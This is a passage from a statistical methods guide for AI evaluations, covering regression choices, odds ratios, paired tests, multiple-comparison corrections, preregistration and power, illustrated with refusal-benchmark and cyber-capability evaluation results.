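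Gelman disagreed with Gomila's recommendation in a blog post, *Linear or logistic regression with binary outcomes* (2020). He expects logistic regression to be more accurate, especially when data are sparse, but thinks the choice often makes little difference. He advises converting the logistic results into average differences in probability, comparing these with the linear coefficients, and looking more closely at the data if the two differ.

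Regression is most useful when the models answered different items. Suppose two models each refuse 10% of benign prompts and 90% of harmful ones. One model answers 80 benign and 20 harmful prompts, and the other answers 20 benign and 80 harmful ones. Their expected overall refusal rates are 26% and 74%, although the models behave identically. A logistic regression with a term for prompt type removes the difference.

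The analyst could also average within each type and give the two types equal weight, which puts both models at 50%. This is simpler than regression when there are only one or two categories. But if the prompts vary in task area, tier, language and attack method, many combinations will contain few answers or none. A regression can still estimate the effects by assuming that they add up on the log-odds scale.

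In the conference talk *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, Kuhn and Couch (2025), who work at the software company Posit, call Miller's paper "not wrong statistically, but very myopic". They recommend established regression methods that can handle passes and failures, partial credit and rankings. A single regression can include random effects for questions and human raters, and compare versions within a family of models.

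One example uses the 25 programming questions from the vitals package, with answers graded as incorrect, partially correct or correct. Claude 4 Sonnet has 1.73 times GPT-4.1's odds of reaching any given grade, with a 95% interval from 0.92 to 3.26 and p = 0.16. A Bayesian version gives a 92% probability that Claude is better, which expresses about the same amount of evidence in a form that is easier to interpret. The regression also estimates how difficult each question is, which a comparison of two averages does not.

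The regression in the talk has a random intercept for each question but no random slopes, so its interval assumes that the gap between two models is the same on all 25 questions. Miller's item differences don't require this assumption. For a plain comparison of two models on the same items, his formulas are therefore arguably safer than the regression, though Kuhn and Couch are right that the formulas cover a narrow range of designs.

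Luettgau and colleagues object to averaging before the analysis because, they say, it removes the variation between repeated answers and makes overconfident conclusions more likely. The criticism is fair when an analyst reduces each benchmark to one figure and treats it as exact. Averaging the answers to each item avoids this problem if the analyst calculates the standard error from the spread of the item averages, as described earlier.

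They also say that paired comparisons need the same number of data points in each group, so the analyst has to pad or discard data. But if one model has five answers to an item and the other has four, the analyst can still average each model's answers and subtract one average from the other. Such differences are slightly noisier than the rest, and a regression can give them less weight. The weighting only matters when the number of answers varies a lot.

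### Two odds ratios from the same data

Suppose a test has two equal-sized groups of prompts. Model A refuses 10% of the time in one group and 90% in the other. On each prompt, Model B's odds of refusing are three times Model A's.

| Prompts | Model A | Model B | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely refused | 10% | 25% | 15 points | 3 |
| Usually refused | 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 points | 3 |
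| All | 50% | 60.7% | 10.7 points | 1.55 |

The odds ratio is 3 for each prompt but 1.55 for the models' average rates. The first figure is the conditional odds ratio, which compares the models on the same prompt and is estimated by a logistic regression with item effects. The second is the marginal odds ratio, which compares the average rates. Neither is biased, since both models answered the same prompts. Odds ratios can differ in this way without any bias, a property called non-collapsibility. Differences in percentage points don't have this property. The differences for the two prompts, 15 and 6.4 points, average to 10.7 points, which is also the difference between the models' average rates.

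The gap arises because a given change in log-odds moves a rate near 0% or 100% by only a few points. If model A refuses an item at rate q, model B refuses it at rate

3q / (1 + 2q).

For q = 50% this is 75%. But the curve bends downwards, so the average of its values at 10% and 90% is only 60.7%. Freedman uses the same curve to prove the general result. If every item has the same conditional odds ratio and the item rates are not all equal, the marginal odds ratio is closer to 1 than the conditional one, and on the same side of 1.

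When the item effects follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ on the log-odds scale, a standard approximation links the two. For a conditional log odds ratio β,

marginal log odds ratio ≈ β / √(1 + 0.346σ²)

The constant comes from replacing the logistic curve with a normal curve of similar shape. The table shows the formula's results for a conditional odds ratio of 3.

| Spread of items (σ) | Conditional odds ratio | Marginal odds ratio |
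|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.7 |

The approximation works less well when the items fall into two clumps. In the example with rates of 10% and 90%, σ is 2.2 and the formula gives 1.96 instead of 1.55.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing, such as a person's name. Among the questions the models tried to answer, the error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0% when the detail was missing. The marginal odds ratio was 1.69, while the conditional odds ratio, from a mixed-effects regression, was 4.12 (95% interval 2.76 to 6.14).

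Sadi and colleagues attribute the gap to the large differences in difficulty between questions (σ = 2.8). The formula largely supports this explanation. Dividing the logarithm of 4.12, which is 1.42, by √(1 + 0.346 × 2.8²) = 1.93 gives 0.73, so the predicted marginal odds ratio is e^0.73, or about 2.1.

The remaining gap between 2.1 and 1.69 probably reflects which questions the models answered. When a detail was missing, they asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time, and the error rates exclude those cases. In 469 cases, a model answered both versions of a question. It got only the full version right in 97 of these and only the incomplete version right in 20. These counts imply an error rate of about 36% on the full versions in these cases, compared with 39.1% overall, so the models tended to skip the harder questions. In the same cases, the marginal odds ratio is 1.96,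 close to the predicted 2.1.

Odds ratios from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare. A safeguard with a conditional odds ratio of 3 would have a marginal odds ratio of 2.6 on a fairly uniform set of prompts and 1.7 on a very varied one. Even within one study, adding a covariate that predicts the outcome usually moves the other odds ratios away from 1. *Recovering Effect Sizes from Dichotomous Variables Using Logistic Regression*, a post on a Harvard education research blog, warns that this happens even in randomised trials, where the treatment is unrelated to the covariates. A report of an odds ratio should therefore list the other terms in the regression.

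### Interactions depend on the scale

How the analyst measures an effect can determine whether there is an interaction, such as a safeguard working better against some kinds of attack than others. In this invented example, a new safeguard reduces the attack success rate in two categories of harm.

| Category | Before | After | Fall in points | Ratio of rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
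| Fraud | 50% | 40% | 10 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Weapons | 10% | 5% | 5 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The safeguard has a larger effect on fraud than on weapons when measured in percentage points, but a smaller one when measured in odds. The two measures also disagree in real results from RefusalBench. From the borderline tier to the dual-use tier, the gap between Anthropic's models and the others shrinks slightly, from 77 to 75 percentage points, while the odds ratio rises from 68 to infinity.

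Percentage points are the better scale for a question about harm, because the expected number of harmful answers is the rate multiplied by the number of attempts. If attackers make 10,000 attempts in each category, the safeguard prevents 1,000 harmful answers about fraud and 500 about weapons. An evaluator who judges an answer about weapons to be more than twice as harmful as one about fraud would still value the weapons reduction more.

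A question about mechanism, such as whether the safeguard works the same way in both categories, should be analysed on the scale on which that mechanism has a constant effect. Log-odds are a reasonable choice if the safeguard somewhat increases the model's tendency to refuse and each prompt has its own threshold for refusal. But suppose the safeguard is a filter that randomly blocks half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. It would reduce a success rate of 50% to 25% and one of 10% to 5%. The ratio of rates would be 0.5 in both categories, but the odds ratios would be 0.33 and 0.47. A logistic regression would therefore show an interaction even though the filter treats both categories alike.

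Some interactions exist on every scale. Grok refuses benign prompts slightly less often than GPT-5.4 Mini but refuses borderline prompts far more often. Changing the scale cannot make these two differences go in the same direction, though the benign difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The choice of scale matters especially when a study estimates what would have happened without a safeguard. Suppose a general update reduces the success rate of fraud attacks from 50% to 40%. The weapons category receives the same update and a new filter, and its success rate falls from 10% to 5%. To isolate the filter's effect, the analyst assumes that the update alone would have had the same effect in both categories.

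If the effect is the same in percentage points, the weapons rate would have fallen to 0%, so the filter seems to have added 5 points. If the effect is the same in log-odds, the rate would have fallen to 6.9%, so the filter seems to have removed about 2 points. Economists call this design difference-in-differences. *Misleading Estimates from Nonlinear Models with a Binary Outcome* (Curran, Meyer and Wu, 2026) notes that a linear regression can give a biased answer here if the effects add up on a curved scale. The data in this example can't show which scale is right, but results from several earlier updates might.

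Many published tests of interactions use the log-odds scale without discussing the choice. For example, Encarnación and colleagues tested whether web search affected accuracy differently in ChatGPT's web interface than in the API. Their mixed-effects regression tests whether the odds ratio differs between the two, but the effect in percentage points might not follow the same pattern. Reporting all four accuracy rates, with and without search in each interface, lets readers check both scales.

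### From a regression back to percentage points

An analyst can fit a logistic regression and still report a difference in percentage points.

1. Fit the regression with the model, item and covariate terms that the design calls for.
2. For every item, calculate the fitted probability of refusal for model A, then for model B, leaving everything else unchanged.
3. Average each model's probabilities over the items and subtract.
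4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for many plausible sets of coefficients. The middle 95% of the resulting differences is the interval.

For step 4, a Bayesian regression gives posterior draws of the coefficients. With a non-Bayesian regression, the analyst can resample whole items, or clusters of items, and refit the model each time. Gelman calls the result of step 3 an average predictive comparison, and economists call it an average partial effect.

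In a balanced design, averaging the predictions of an ordinary logistic regression reproduces the observed difference in proportions. The earlier regression of RefusalBench results on model and tier was wrong about Grok on benign prompts, but its predictions averaged over the three tiers exactly match the observed averages of 46.2% for Grok and 20.7% for GPT-5.4 Mini, a difference of 25.5 points. The marginal odds ratio calculated from these averages is 3.3, while the regression's conditional odds ratio is 5.3.

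This agreement follows from the equations that maximum likelihood solves, which require each model's average fitted probability to equal its observed rate. Freedman used these equations to prove that the averaged probabilities approach the right answer in a large randomised experiment even if the regression is wrong. In his simulation, the averaged probabilities gave a log odds ratio of 0.937, compared with a true value of 0.939. With random effects, the average fitted probability only approximately equals the observed rate, because partial pooling moves the fitted values.

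In the results from Sadi and colleagues, the error rate on full questions was about 36% for the cases where a model answered both versions. With this rate and the conditional odds ratio of 4.12, the approximation above gives an increase of about 18 points when a detail is missing, which sounds much smaller than the odds ratio does. Converting the odds ratio's limits of 2.76 and 6.14 in the same way gives an interval from 13 to 23 points. This interval is rough because it treats the 36% and the item spread as known. The plain paired difference is (97 − 20)/469, or 16.4 points, so the two methods agree well.

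The average in step 3 has to match the estimand. For the fixed-benchmark rate, the analyst averages over the items in the test, using their estimated effects. For the generalised rate, the analyst averages over new item effects drawn from the fitted distribution. Setting the item effect to zero gives the rate on a typical item, which can be quite different from the average rate. If a model refuses the typical item 10% of the time and σ is 2, its average refusal rate is about 20%, because items with high refusal rates raise the average more than items with low rates lower it.

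A similar mistake can happen with three or more groups. Curran and colleagues simulated a trial with success rates of 5% in the control group, 25% with one treatment and 45% with another, so the first treatment's true effect was 20 percentage points. They used probit regression, a close relative of logistic regression. When half of the sample received the second treatment, the common method of averaging over everyone overstated the first treatment's effect by 38%. This method added the first treatment's effect to people who already had the second, a combination that nobody in the trial received.

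In an evaluation of three models with a separate 0-or-1 column for each, this mistake would code some rows as both Grok and GPT-5.4 Mini, so the estimated refusal rate would include predictions for a model that cannot exist. The analyst can avoid this by setting all the model columns to the values for model A in every row, then to the values for model B. The average should also cover only items that fit the claim, such as benign prompts for a claim about over-refusal.

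### NIST's comparison

AI 800-3, the NIST report by Keller and colleagues, compares averages with mixed-effects logistic regression (a GLMM) using simulated data and the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). The benchmarks test capabilities, but the same methods apply to refusals.

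NIST's summary compares three intervals for generalised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. The simple average, with a standard error that ignores repeated trials, gives the widest interval, though a valid one. Averaging several trials per question gives a narrower interval, and the GLMM gives the narrowest. All three methods give similar estimates. According to the summary, the GLMM is more precise when it is well specified. It requires more assumptions but provides ways to check some of them.

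The GLMM gives other useful information too. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were especially difficult for the 22 models, and the estimated difficulties had little relation to the question writers' difficulty labels. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, a set of models averaged about 83%. The models were more consistent on each question in the data-tables task than in the logical-fallacies task, but varied more between questions. Repeated trials would therefore improve precision more on the fallacies task, while extra questions are needed more on the tables task.

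### When the narrower interval is justified

The width of an interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so assumptions that narrow it by 20% have the same effect on width as 56% more items. For RefusalBench, that would be like having 220 prompts instead of 141. Because the assumptions take the place of 79 additional prompts, an evaluator should be about as confident in them as in the results from 79 real prompts.

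A GLMM can gain precision by assuming that item effects follow a normal distribution. The assumption is fairly harmless when most rates are moderate, but riskier when a model refuses nearly everything. Five refusals in five answers are compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 20 or 1 in 10,000, so the regression's estimate then depends on the assumed distribution.

The other gain comes from sharing information between models. If 21 other models do badly on an item, their results help estimate its difficulty for the 22nd. This works when largely the same items are hard for every model. Refusals may depend more on each developer's policy. DeepSeek R1 and the Anthropic models, for example, tend to refuse different prompts. A regression that gives all models the same item effects would then use misleading information from the other models, and its interval could be too narrow.

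The analyst can test the interval by repeatedly splitting the items at random into two halves, keeping clusters together, and fitting the regression to each half. If the standard errors are right, the two estimates of the model's average rate should differ by more than 1.96 × √2 standard errors in about 5% of the splits. A much higher share means the intervals are too narrow. The check needs a fair number of items, and it can't detect a benchmark that represents the wrong population.

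The narrower interval is most convincing when there are many items but few trials per item, the models mostly agree on which items are hard, and the regression passes this check. If only the GLMM's interval excludes a difference of zero, the evaluator should report both intervals and say that the evidence depends on the regression's assumptions.

### Choosing an analysis

For most comparisons of two models on one shared set of prompts, paired item averages are the better default because they give the difference in percentage points and need no random slopes. Regression's extra assumptions become more worthwhile as the design gets less balanced or the analyst wants to separate more sources of variation. The table assumes the analyst has already chosen between the fixed-benchmark and generalised rates.

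| Design or purpose | Suggested analysis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same items for both models, several dozen or more, moderate rates | Average of item differences, with clustered errors if items are related | Few assumptions, and the result is in percentage points |
| Fewer than about 20 items or templates | More items if possible; otherwise a Bayesian regression under several priors | Neither method can make up for missing items |
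| A single rate near 0% or 100% | Wilson or Clopper-Pearson interval, counting items or clusters | The textbook interval fails and a regression adds little |
| A comparison where one model always or never refuses | Plain rates, plus a regression with Firth's correction or a prior | Ordinary logistic regression has no finite estimate |
| Different items for each model, with one or two known categories | Average within categories, then use the same weights for both models | Corrects for the mix of items without a regression |
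| Different items for each model, with many covariates | Logistic regression, then fitted probabilities averaged over one common set of items | Many combinations of covariates have too few answers to average |
| Variation from items, templates, judges and model versions | Mixed-effects logistic regression with the relevant random slopes | Estimates each source of variation separately |
| Finding difficult or faulty items | Mixed-effects logistic regression on many models | Estimates item difficulty with partial pooling |
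| Expected harm in use | Rates weighted by how often each kind of request occurs | Harm depends on the number of harmful answers |
| Whether a safeguard works the same way everywhere | Logistic regression with an interaction, plus the underlying rates | The result may depend on the scale |

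## Differences between models and spurious significance

When two models answer the same prompts, the evidence of a difference between them comes from the prompts that one model passes and the other fails. Suppose each model answers 200 harmful prompts once. Model A produces the forbidden output on 20 prompts, model B on 30, and both on 15.

| | B fails | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | 15 | 5 |
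| A passes | 15 | 165 |

An unpaired test treats the failure rates of 10% and 15% as if they came from two separate sets of 200 prompts. The standard error of the difference is then √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 3.3 percentage points. The 5-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors, so p is about 0.13.

McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the 20 discordant prompts, where one model fails and the other passes. It ignores the other 180 because both models had the same result on them. If the models had the same failure rate, each would be equally likely to be the one that failed on a discordant prompt. A split at least as uneven as 5 to 15 would then have a probability of 0.04, so the same data now give a significant difference at the 5% level.

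For an interval, the analyst scores each prompt 1 if only B fails, −1 if only A fails and 0 otherwise. With d as the share of discordant prompts and δ as the gap between the rates, the paired standard error is

√((d − δ²)/n) = √((0.10 − 0.0025)/200) = 2.2 points.

The 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.7 to 9.3 points with pairing and from −1.5 to 11.5 without it. The two models' results have a correlation of 0.56, so pairing removes 55% of the variance of the estimated gap. An unpaired comparison would need about 2.2 times as many prompts for the same precision.

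A reader can't calculate the paired standard error from two models' published scores, so Miller advises evaluators to report the difference, its standard error and the correlation between the models' scores on individual questions. In his invented example, counting wins would favour the model that scores higher on two of three benchmarks, but the only significant difference is the other model's lead on the third.

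Pairing helps only if the models tend to fail on the same prompts. If the failures in the example were unrelated, both models would fail on about three prompts, leaving 17 prompts where only one model fails and 27 where only the other does, and the p-value would be about 0.17. If the models tend to fail on different prompts, the paired standard error is larger than the unpaired one, but it is still the right one to use.

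### Several answers to each prompt

McNemar's test needs a single outcome per model and prompt. With several answers, the analyst can use the item differences described earlier. Miller splits the variance of their average into three parts:

(ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n

Here ω² is the variance across items of the true difference between the models, σ_A² and σ_B² are the within-item variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per item. More answers per item shrink only the last two terms. With few items, a sign-flip test can replace the normal approximation. The analyst randomly keeps or reverses the sign of each item's difference and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the average difference is at least as large as the observed one.

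Weidener and colleagues instead applied McNemar's test to single trials when they compared versions of Claude Opus. They paired the two versions' answers by trial number, first with first and so on. But trial numbers are arbitrary, and this method also counts each trial as a separate item. Between versions 4.6 and 4.7, it gives 112 discordant pairs in one direction and one in the other.

The majority answer changed to refusal on all 23 prompts mentioned earlier, so p is about 0.0000002. Twenty-one of these prompts are benign, and each triple has only one benign prompt, so the changes come from at least 21 different triples. The conclusion that Opus 4.7 refuses more therefore holds even when the analyst counts prompts or triples.

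### Overlapping intervals

In the example with 200 prompts, the Wilson interval runs from 6.6% to 14.9% for model A and from 10.7% to 20.6% for model B. The intervals overlap considerably, yet the difference is statistically significant in the paired test.

Whether two confidence intervals overlap is a poor guide to significance, even for unpaired results. Suppose two independent rates have the same standard error, SE. Their 95% intervals stop overlapping when the rates are 3.92 SE apart. The standard error of the difference is √2 × SE, so a gap of 2.77 SE is enough for significance at the 5% level. Two intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006.

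Non-overlapping intervals are therefore good evidence that two models differ, but overlap is not evidence that they are equal. In HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues treat partial overlap as inconclusive, a rule that would miss the difference between models A and B. An interval for the difference itself avoids this problem, and Bayesian software can compute it by subtracting one model's rate from the other's in every posterior draw.

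### New prompts, new models and new providers

A difference that is significant for new prompts may not be significant for new models. The earlier RefusalBench regression gave an odds ratio of 21.03 for Anthropic's four models against 14 others, with two very different 95% intervals.

The interval clustered by prompt, 14.58 to 30.34, reflects how much the result could vary if the study were repeated with new prompts and the same 18 models. Each model's general tendency to refuse would stay the same, so 141 prompts are enough to measure the gap between these particular models fairly precisely.

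The interval clustered by model, 5.70 to 77.55, shows how much the estimate could vary if the study were repeated with new models, some from Anthropic and the rest from other providers. All of a model's answers come from the same provider, so for this purpose the 12,684 answers amount to 18 observations, one per model.

Both intervals exclude an odds ratio of 1, and Weidener and colleagues conclude that provider identity is the main source of variation in refusals. But the regression compares Anthropic with the 11 other providers combined. Testing a general claim about providers would require treating the provider as the unit of analysis, which leaves 12 observations, only one of them from Anthropic.

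With only 12 providers, a ranking can establish little. Anthropic's models refuse 78.9% of the time on average, which puts the company second, behind Moonshot AI, whose one model refuses 94.6% of the time. A provider picked at random would be in the top two one time in six, so the one-sided p-value is 0.17. Even first place would give a p-value of 0.08, and testing more prompts or more Anthropic models would not lower it, because it depends only on the number of providers.

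The four Anthropic models may not be four independent observations. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 refuse 75.0%, 75.0% and 74.6% of the time. If one filter outside the models produces most of these refusals, as the paper suggests, the study has tested that filter four times. The paper reports that the effect keeps its direction when any one Anthropic model is removed. This shows that no single model is responsible, but it doesn't add a second provider.

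The other companies don't show a consistent provider effect either. OpenAI's two models refuse 65.8% and 20.7% of the time, a gap of 45 points. The data support the narrower claim that these four models, as Anthropic offered them in May 2026, refused such prompts far more often than most of the others did. That claim is enough for someone choosing between these models.

### 171 comparisons

RefusalBench's 19 models form 19 × 18 / 2 = 171 pairs. If all 19 had the same true refusal rate, testing every pair at the 5% level would give about 8.6 false positives on average. The chance of at least one would be about 90%, assuming equally precise, normally distributed estimates. False positives come in groups, because each model appears in 18 pairs and a model with an unlucky set of answers can seem to differ from ten others.

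Statisticians correct for multiple testing within a family, a set of tests that the analyst considers together. Some corrections limit the familywise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive in the family. Others limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 171 pairs, a difference is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/171, or about 0.00029.

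Holm's method also limits the familywise error rate but rejects at least as many null hypotheses as the Bonferroni correction. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares them in turn with 0.05/m, 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and rejects each null hypothesis until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate. For m comparisons, the analyst finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m. The results with the k smallest p-values count as significant.

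In this invented family of five tests, the three methods give one, two and four significant results.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 (significant) | 0.010 (significant) | 0.010 (significant) |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 (significant) | 0.020 (significant) |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 (significant) |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 (significant) |
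| 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni and Holm are valid however the tests are related, while the usual Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee requires independence or certain kinds of positive dependence. Holm suits a published claim or a release decision, where one false positive could do damage. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search through many harm categories for weaknesses to investigate, because missing a real weakness may be worse than checking a few false positives. Comparing 18 models with one reference model, instead of testing every pair, raises the Bonferroni limit from 0.00029 to 0.0028.

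The result can depend on the family of tests as much as on the method. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) split 190 harmful requests into a request part ("write a script") and an operation part (the harmful act). They translated one part or the other into Chinese or Spanish and compared the refusal rates. They declared a family of six tests for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek before collecting the main data.

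Three of the four comparisons between the parts showed a gap of about 5.3 points, and their discordant requests split 12 to 2, 13 to 3 and 12 to 2. The exact p-values were 0.013, 0.021 and 0.013, so each gap would have been significant on its own. After Holm's correction for the six tests, all three adjusted p-values were 0.065, above the 0.05 threshold. When the correction covered all 46 tests in the main analysis, none of the three gaps was significant under Holm's method. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, the two Spanish gaps were significant, with adjusted p-values of 0.037, and the Chinese one narrowly missed significance at 0.0515.

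A reader who saw only the most favourable of these analyses would be overconfident. By contrast, an exploratory result for Mistral Small 4, with a gap of 13.7 points and a split of 28 to 2, remained significant after Holm's correction over 12 tests, with an adjusted p-value of about 0.00001, so the choice of the family of tests hardly matters here.

### Do hierarchical models need a correction?

Luettgau and colleagues say that HiBayES needs no adjustment for multiple comparisons because it estimates all parameters in one regression. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) make the best-known argument for this position in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*. Classical corrections widen the intervals without changing the estimates. Partial pooling instead moves the estimates towards each other, so fewer differences between them look convincing.

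Estimating everything together is not what provides the protection. Suppose each model's estimated rate has standard error s and the true rates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. Partial pooling multiplies every difference between two models by

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

and multiplies the standard error of the difference by √w. The 95% interval therefore excludes zero only if the raw difference exceeds 1.96/√w of its ordinary standard errors. The table treats τ as known.

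| Spread of the true rates | w | Raw difference needed, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| τ = s/2 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| τ = s | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| τ = 3s | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| No pooling, Bonferroni for 171 pairs | | 3.6 |
| No pooling, no correction | | 1.96 |

Pooling is stricter than Bonferroni when the models are similar, but it makes almost no correction for multiple comparisons when they vary widely. The weak correction makes sense if the true rates follow a normal distribution, because two models picked at random from a wide distribution rarely have nearly equal rates.

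In RefusalBench, by contrast, 11 of the 19 models refuse less than 10% of the time, and the other eight range from 21% to 95%. Suppose the 11 models had exactly the same true rate and the other eight were so scattered that the estimated τ was 3s. The 11 equal models form 55 pairs, of which about 2.8 would be false positives without correction and about 2.1 with partial pooling. The eight scattered models raise the estimated τ, so partial pooling shrinks the differences among the other 11 too little to prevent most of the false positives.

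Gelman and colleagues also reject the aim of classical corrections. They argue that true effects are almost never exactly zero, and that researchers should worry about getting the sign of a difference wrong (a Type S error) or badly misjudging its size (a Type M error). This is reasonable in most social research, but in AI evaluation a difference of zero or nearly zero is more plausible, because two product names may refer to the same model or an update may leave the refusal filter unchanged. For example, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave the same majority answer on all 141 RefusalBench prompts.

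Other Bayesian work is divided on the question. *Rapid and Scalable Bayesian AB Testing* (2023), which compares versions of messages to users, relies on pooling alone for a design with 96 pairwise comparisons. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) calls the issue "still unclear". *Flexible Bayesian Multiple Comparison Adjustment Using Dirichlet Process and Beta-Binomial Model Priors* (2022) builds the correction into the prior by considering every way of sorting the groups into sets with equal values. There are 52 ways to sort five groups and about 5.8 trillion ways to sort 19 models. This approach fits RefusalBench better because it allows some models to be exactly equal and others to be very different.

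The claim also fails for a common type of regression, in which prompts have random effects but each model has an ordinary coefficient. This regression doesn't pool the models, so 171 comparisons between them still need a correction. HiBayES has some extra protection from its rule that two intervals must not overlap. By the earlier calculation, this rule alone would reduce the expected number of false positives among 171 pairs of equal models from 8.6 to about 1.

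### Choices made after seeing the data

A correction for multiple comparisons covers only the tests that the analyst reports. Suppose an analyst could use all the prompts or only the most harmful ones, a strict or a lenient threshold for harm, either of two judges, and a rule that includes or excludes empty answers. That makes 16 possible analyses. If they were independent and each used a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 56%. They share much of their data, so the real chance is lower, but still above 5%. Even an analyst who runs only one of the 16 raises the chance of a false positive by choosing it after looking at the results.

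Comparing models on subsets of prompts is especially risky because the results from different subsets can be nearly independent. If two models are equal and the analyst tests for a difference at the 5% level in each of RefusalBench's eight task areas, the chance of at least one false positive is about 34%.

Zhou and colleagues document several such choices in their multilingual study. In a pilot with two answers per request, they measured how much more often Gemini gave unsafe answers when the operation part was in Chinese than when the request part was. They split the requests by whether the two versions had the same number of translated parts.

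| Rule for scoring a request as unsafe | Gap, numbers differ (53 requests) | Gap, numbers match (38 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Either answer is unsafe | 13.2 points | 0.0 points |
| First answer is unsafe | 5.7 points | 7.9 points |
| Second answer is unsafe | 11.3 points | 0.0 points |

Under the top rule, the 13.2-point gap has a p-value of 0.039, and it seems to arise only where the numbers of translated parts differ. With only the first answers, the pattern reverses. The paper acknowledges that the split depends partly on the scoring rule.

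The choice of judge mattered in the main data too. Under the second judge, two of the three gaps of about 5 points were significant after Holm's correction over six tests, although the estimates moved by only about half a point. Results this close to the significance threshold can easily cross it after a small change in the labels.

The usual remedy is preregistration, in which the evaluator files a dated plan before seeing the results. The plan states the models, prompts, number of trials, judge, definition of a failure, exclusions, main comparison and family of tests. A public registry makes the date easy to check. Zhou and colleagues recorded their six tests in the experiment's configuration file, which they describe as an internal specification rather than third-party registration. An internal specification is weaker evidence than a public record but much better than no plan.

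Preregistering an analysis only helps if the plan settles the choices that could change the result, such as which labels count as refusals. Weidener and colleagues say they specified all tests before evaluating the models, but they count different labels as refusals in their methods and results sections.

Evaluators can still explore the data if they label the results as exploratory. Encarnación and colleagues declared a family of main tests of ChatGPT's web interface and API for Benjamini-Hochberg correction, and reported uncorrected p-values for their exploratory tests, including the separate analyses of each benchmark. The significant accuracy difference on SafetyBench, which they highlight in the introduction, is therefore an exploratory finding and needs confirmation on new prompts. An evaluator with enough prompts can set half aside for confirmation before exploring the rest.

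### How many prompts a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. The usual target is 80%. For two separate sets of independent prompts, with one answer to each, the number needed per model is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², with 1.96 for the 5% significance level and 0.84 for 80% power. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 5% to 3% requires 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0291)/0.0004, or about 1,500 prompts per model.

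If both models answer the same prompts, the bracket becomes d − δ², as in the paired standard error. The number of prompts needed then depends on how often the models disagree.

| Share of prompts where only one model fails | Shared prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 7.7% (failures unrelated) | 1,500 |
| 5% | 970 |
| 3% | 580 |

Small studies also exaggerate the differences they find. With 200 separate prompts per model, the gap between failure rates of 5% and 3% would be significant only about 17% of the time. To be significant, the observed gap would have to be at least 3.8 points, nearly twice the true gap of 2 points, so every significant result would overstate it. Gelman and colleagues call this a Type M error.

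Miller uses his variance formula in the same way. In his example, two models have item scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 with a correlation of 0.5, and he finds that 969 questions are needed to detect a gap of 3 points. However, he takes the variance of the paired differences to be 1/9, while his assumptions give 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12, which lowers the number of questions to about 730. This doesn't affect his broader advice to calculate the smallest detectable difference before running a test. With 198 questions and pass-fail answers, the corrected value gives a smallest detectable difference of about 13 points with one answer per question and about 7 points with ten.

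Encarnación and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed at least 197 questions per benchmark to detect a small difference, such as a rise in accuracy from 80% to 87%. This matches the formula for comparing one rate with a fixed value. Comparing two rates measured on separate sets of questions needs 393 questions per set. Because both interfaces answered the same questions, 197 is enough if their results have a correlation of about 0.5 or more. The study found accuracy differences of only 2 to 3 points, much smaller than it was designed to detect, so their size is uncertain.

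### Three in ten and six in ten

Tests of AI agents often have far fewer runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, April 2026). A newer version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, May 2026).

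Fisher's exact test suits two small sets of independent attempts. It keeps the total of nine successes in 20 attempts fixed and calculates the probability that chance alone would divide the successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6. This probability, the p-value, is 0.37.

This result doesn't show that the two versions are equally capable. A 95% interval for the difference (Newcombe's method, which combines two Wilson intervals) runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 60. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, Fisher's test with ten attempts per version would find a significant difference only about 12% of the time. To detect this difference 80% of the time, AISI would have needed roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each version.

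AISI had other reasons to call the newer version stronger. The newer version was the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Comparing three successes in ten with none in ten gives a p-value of 0.21, but some claims don't require comparing rates, and a single genuine success is enough to show that a model can complete the attack.

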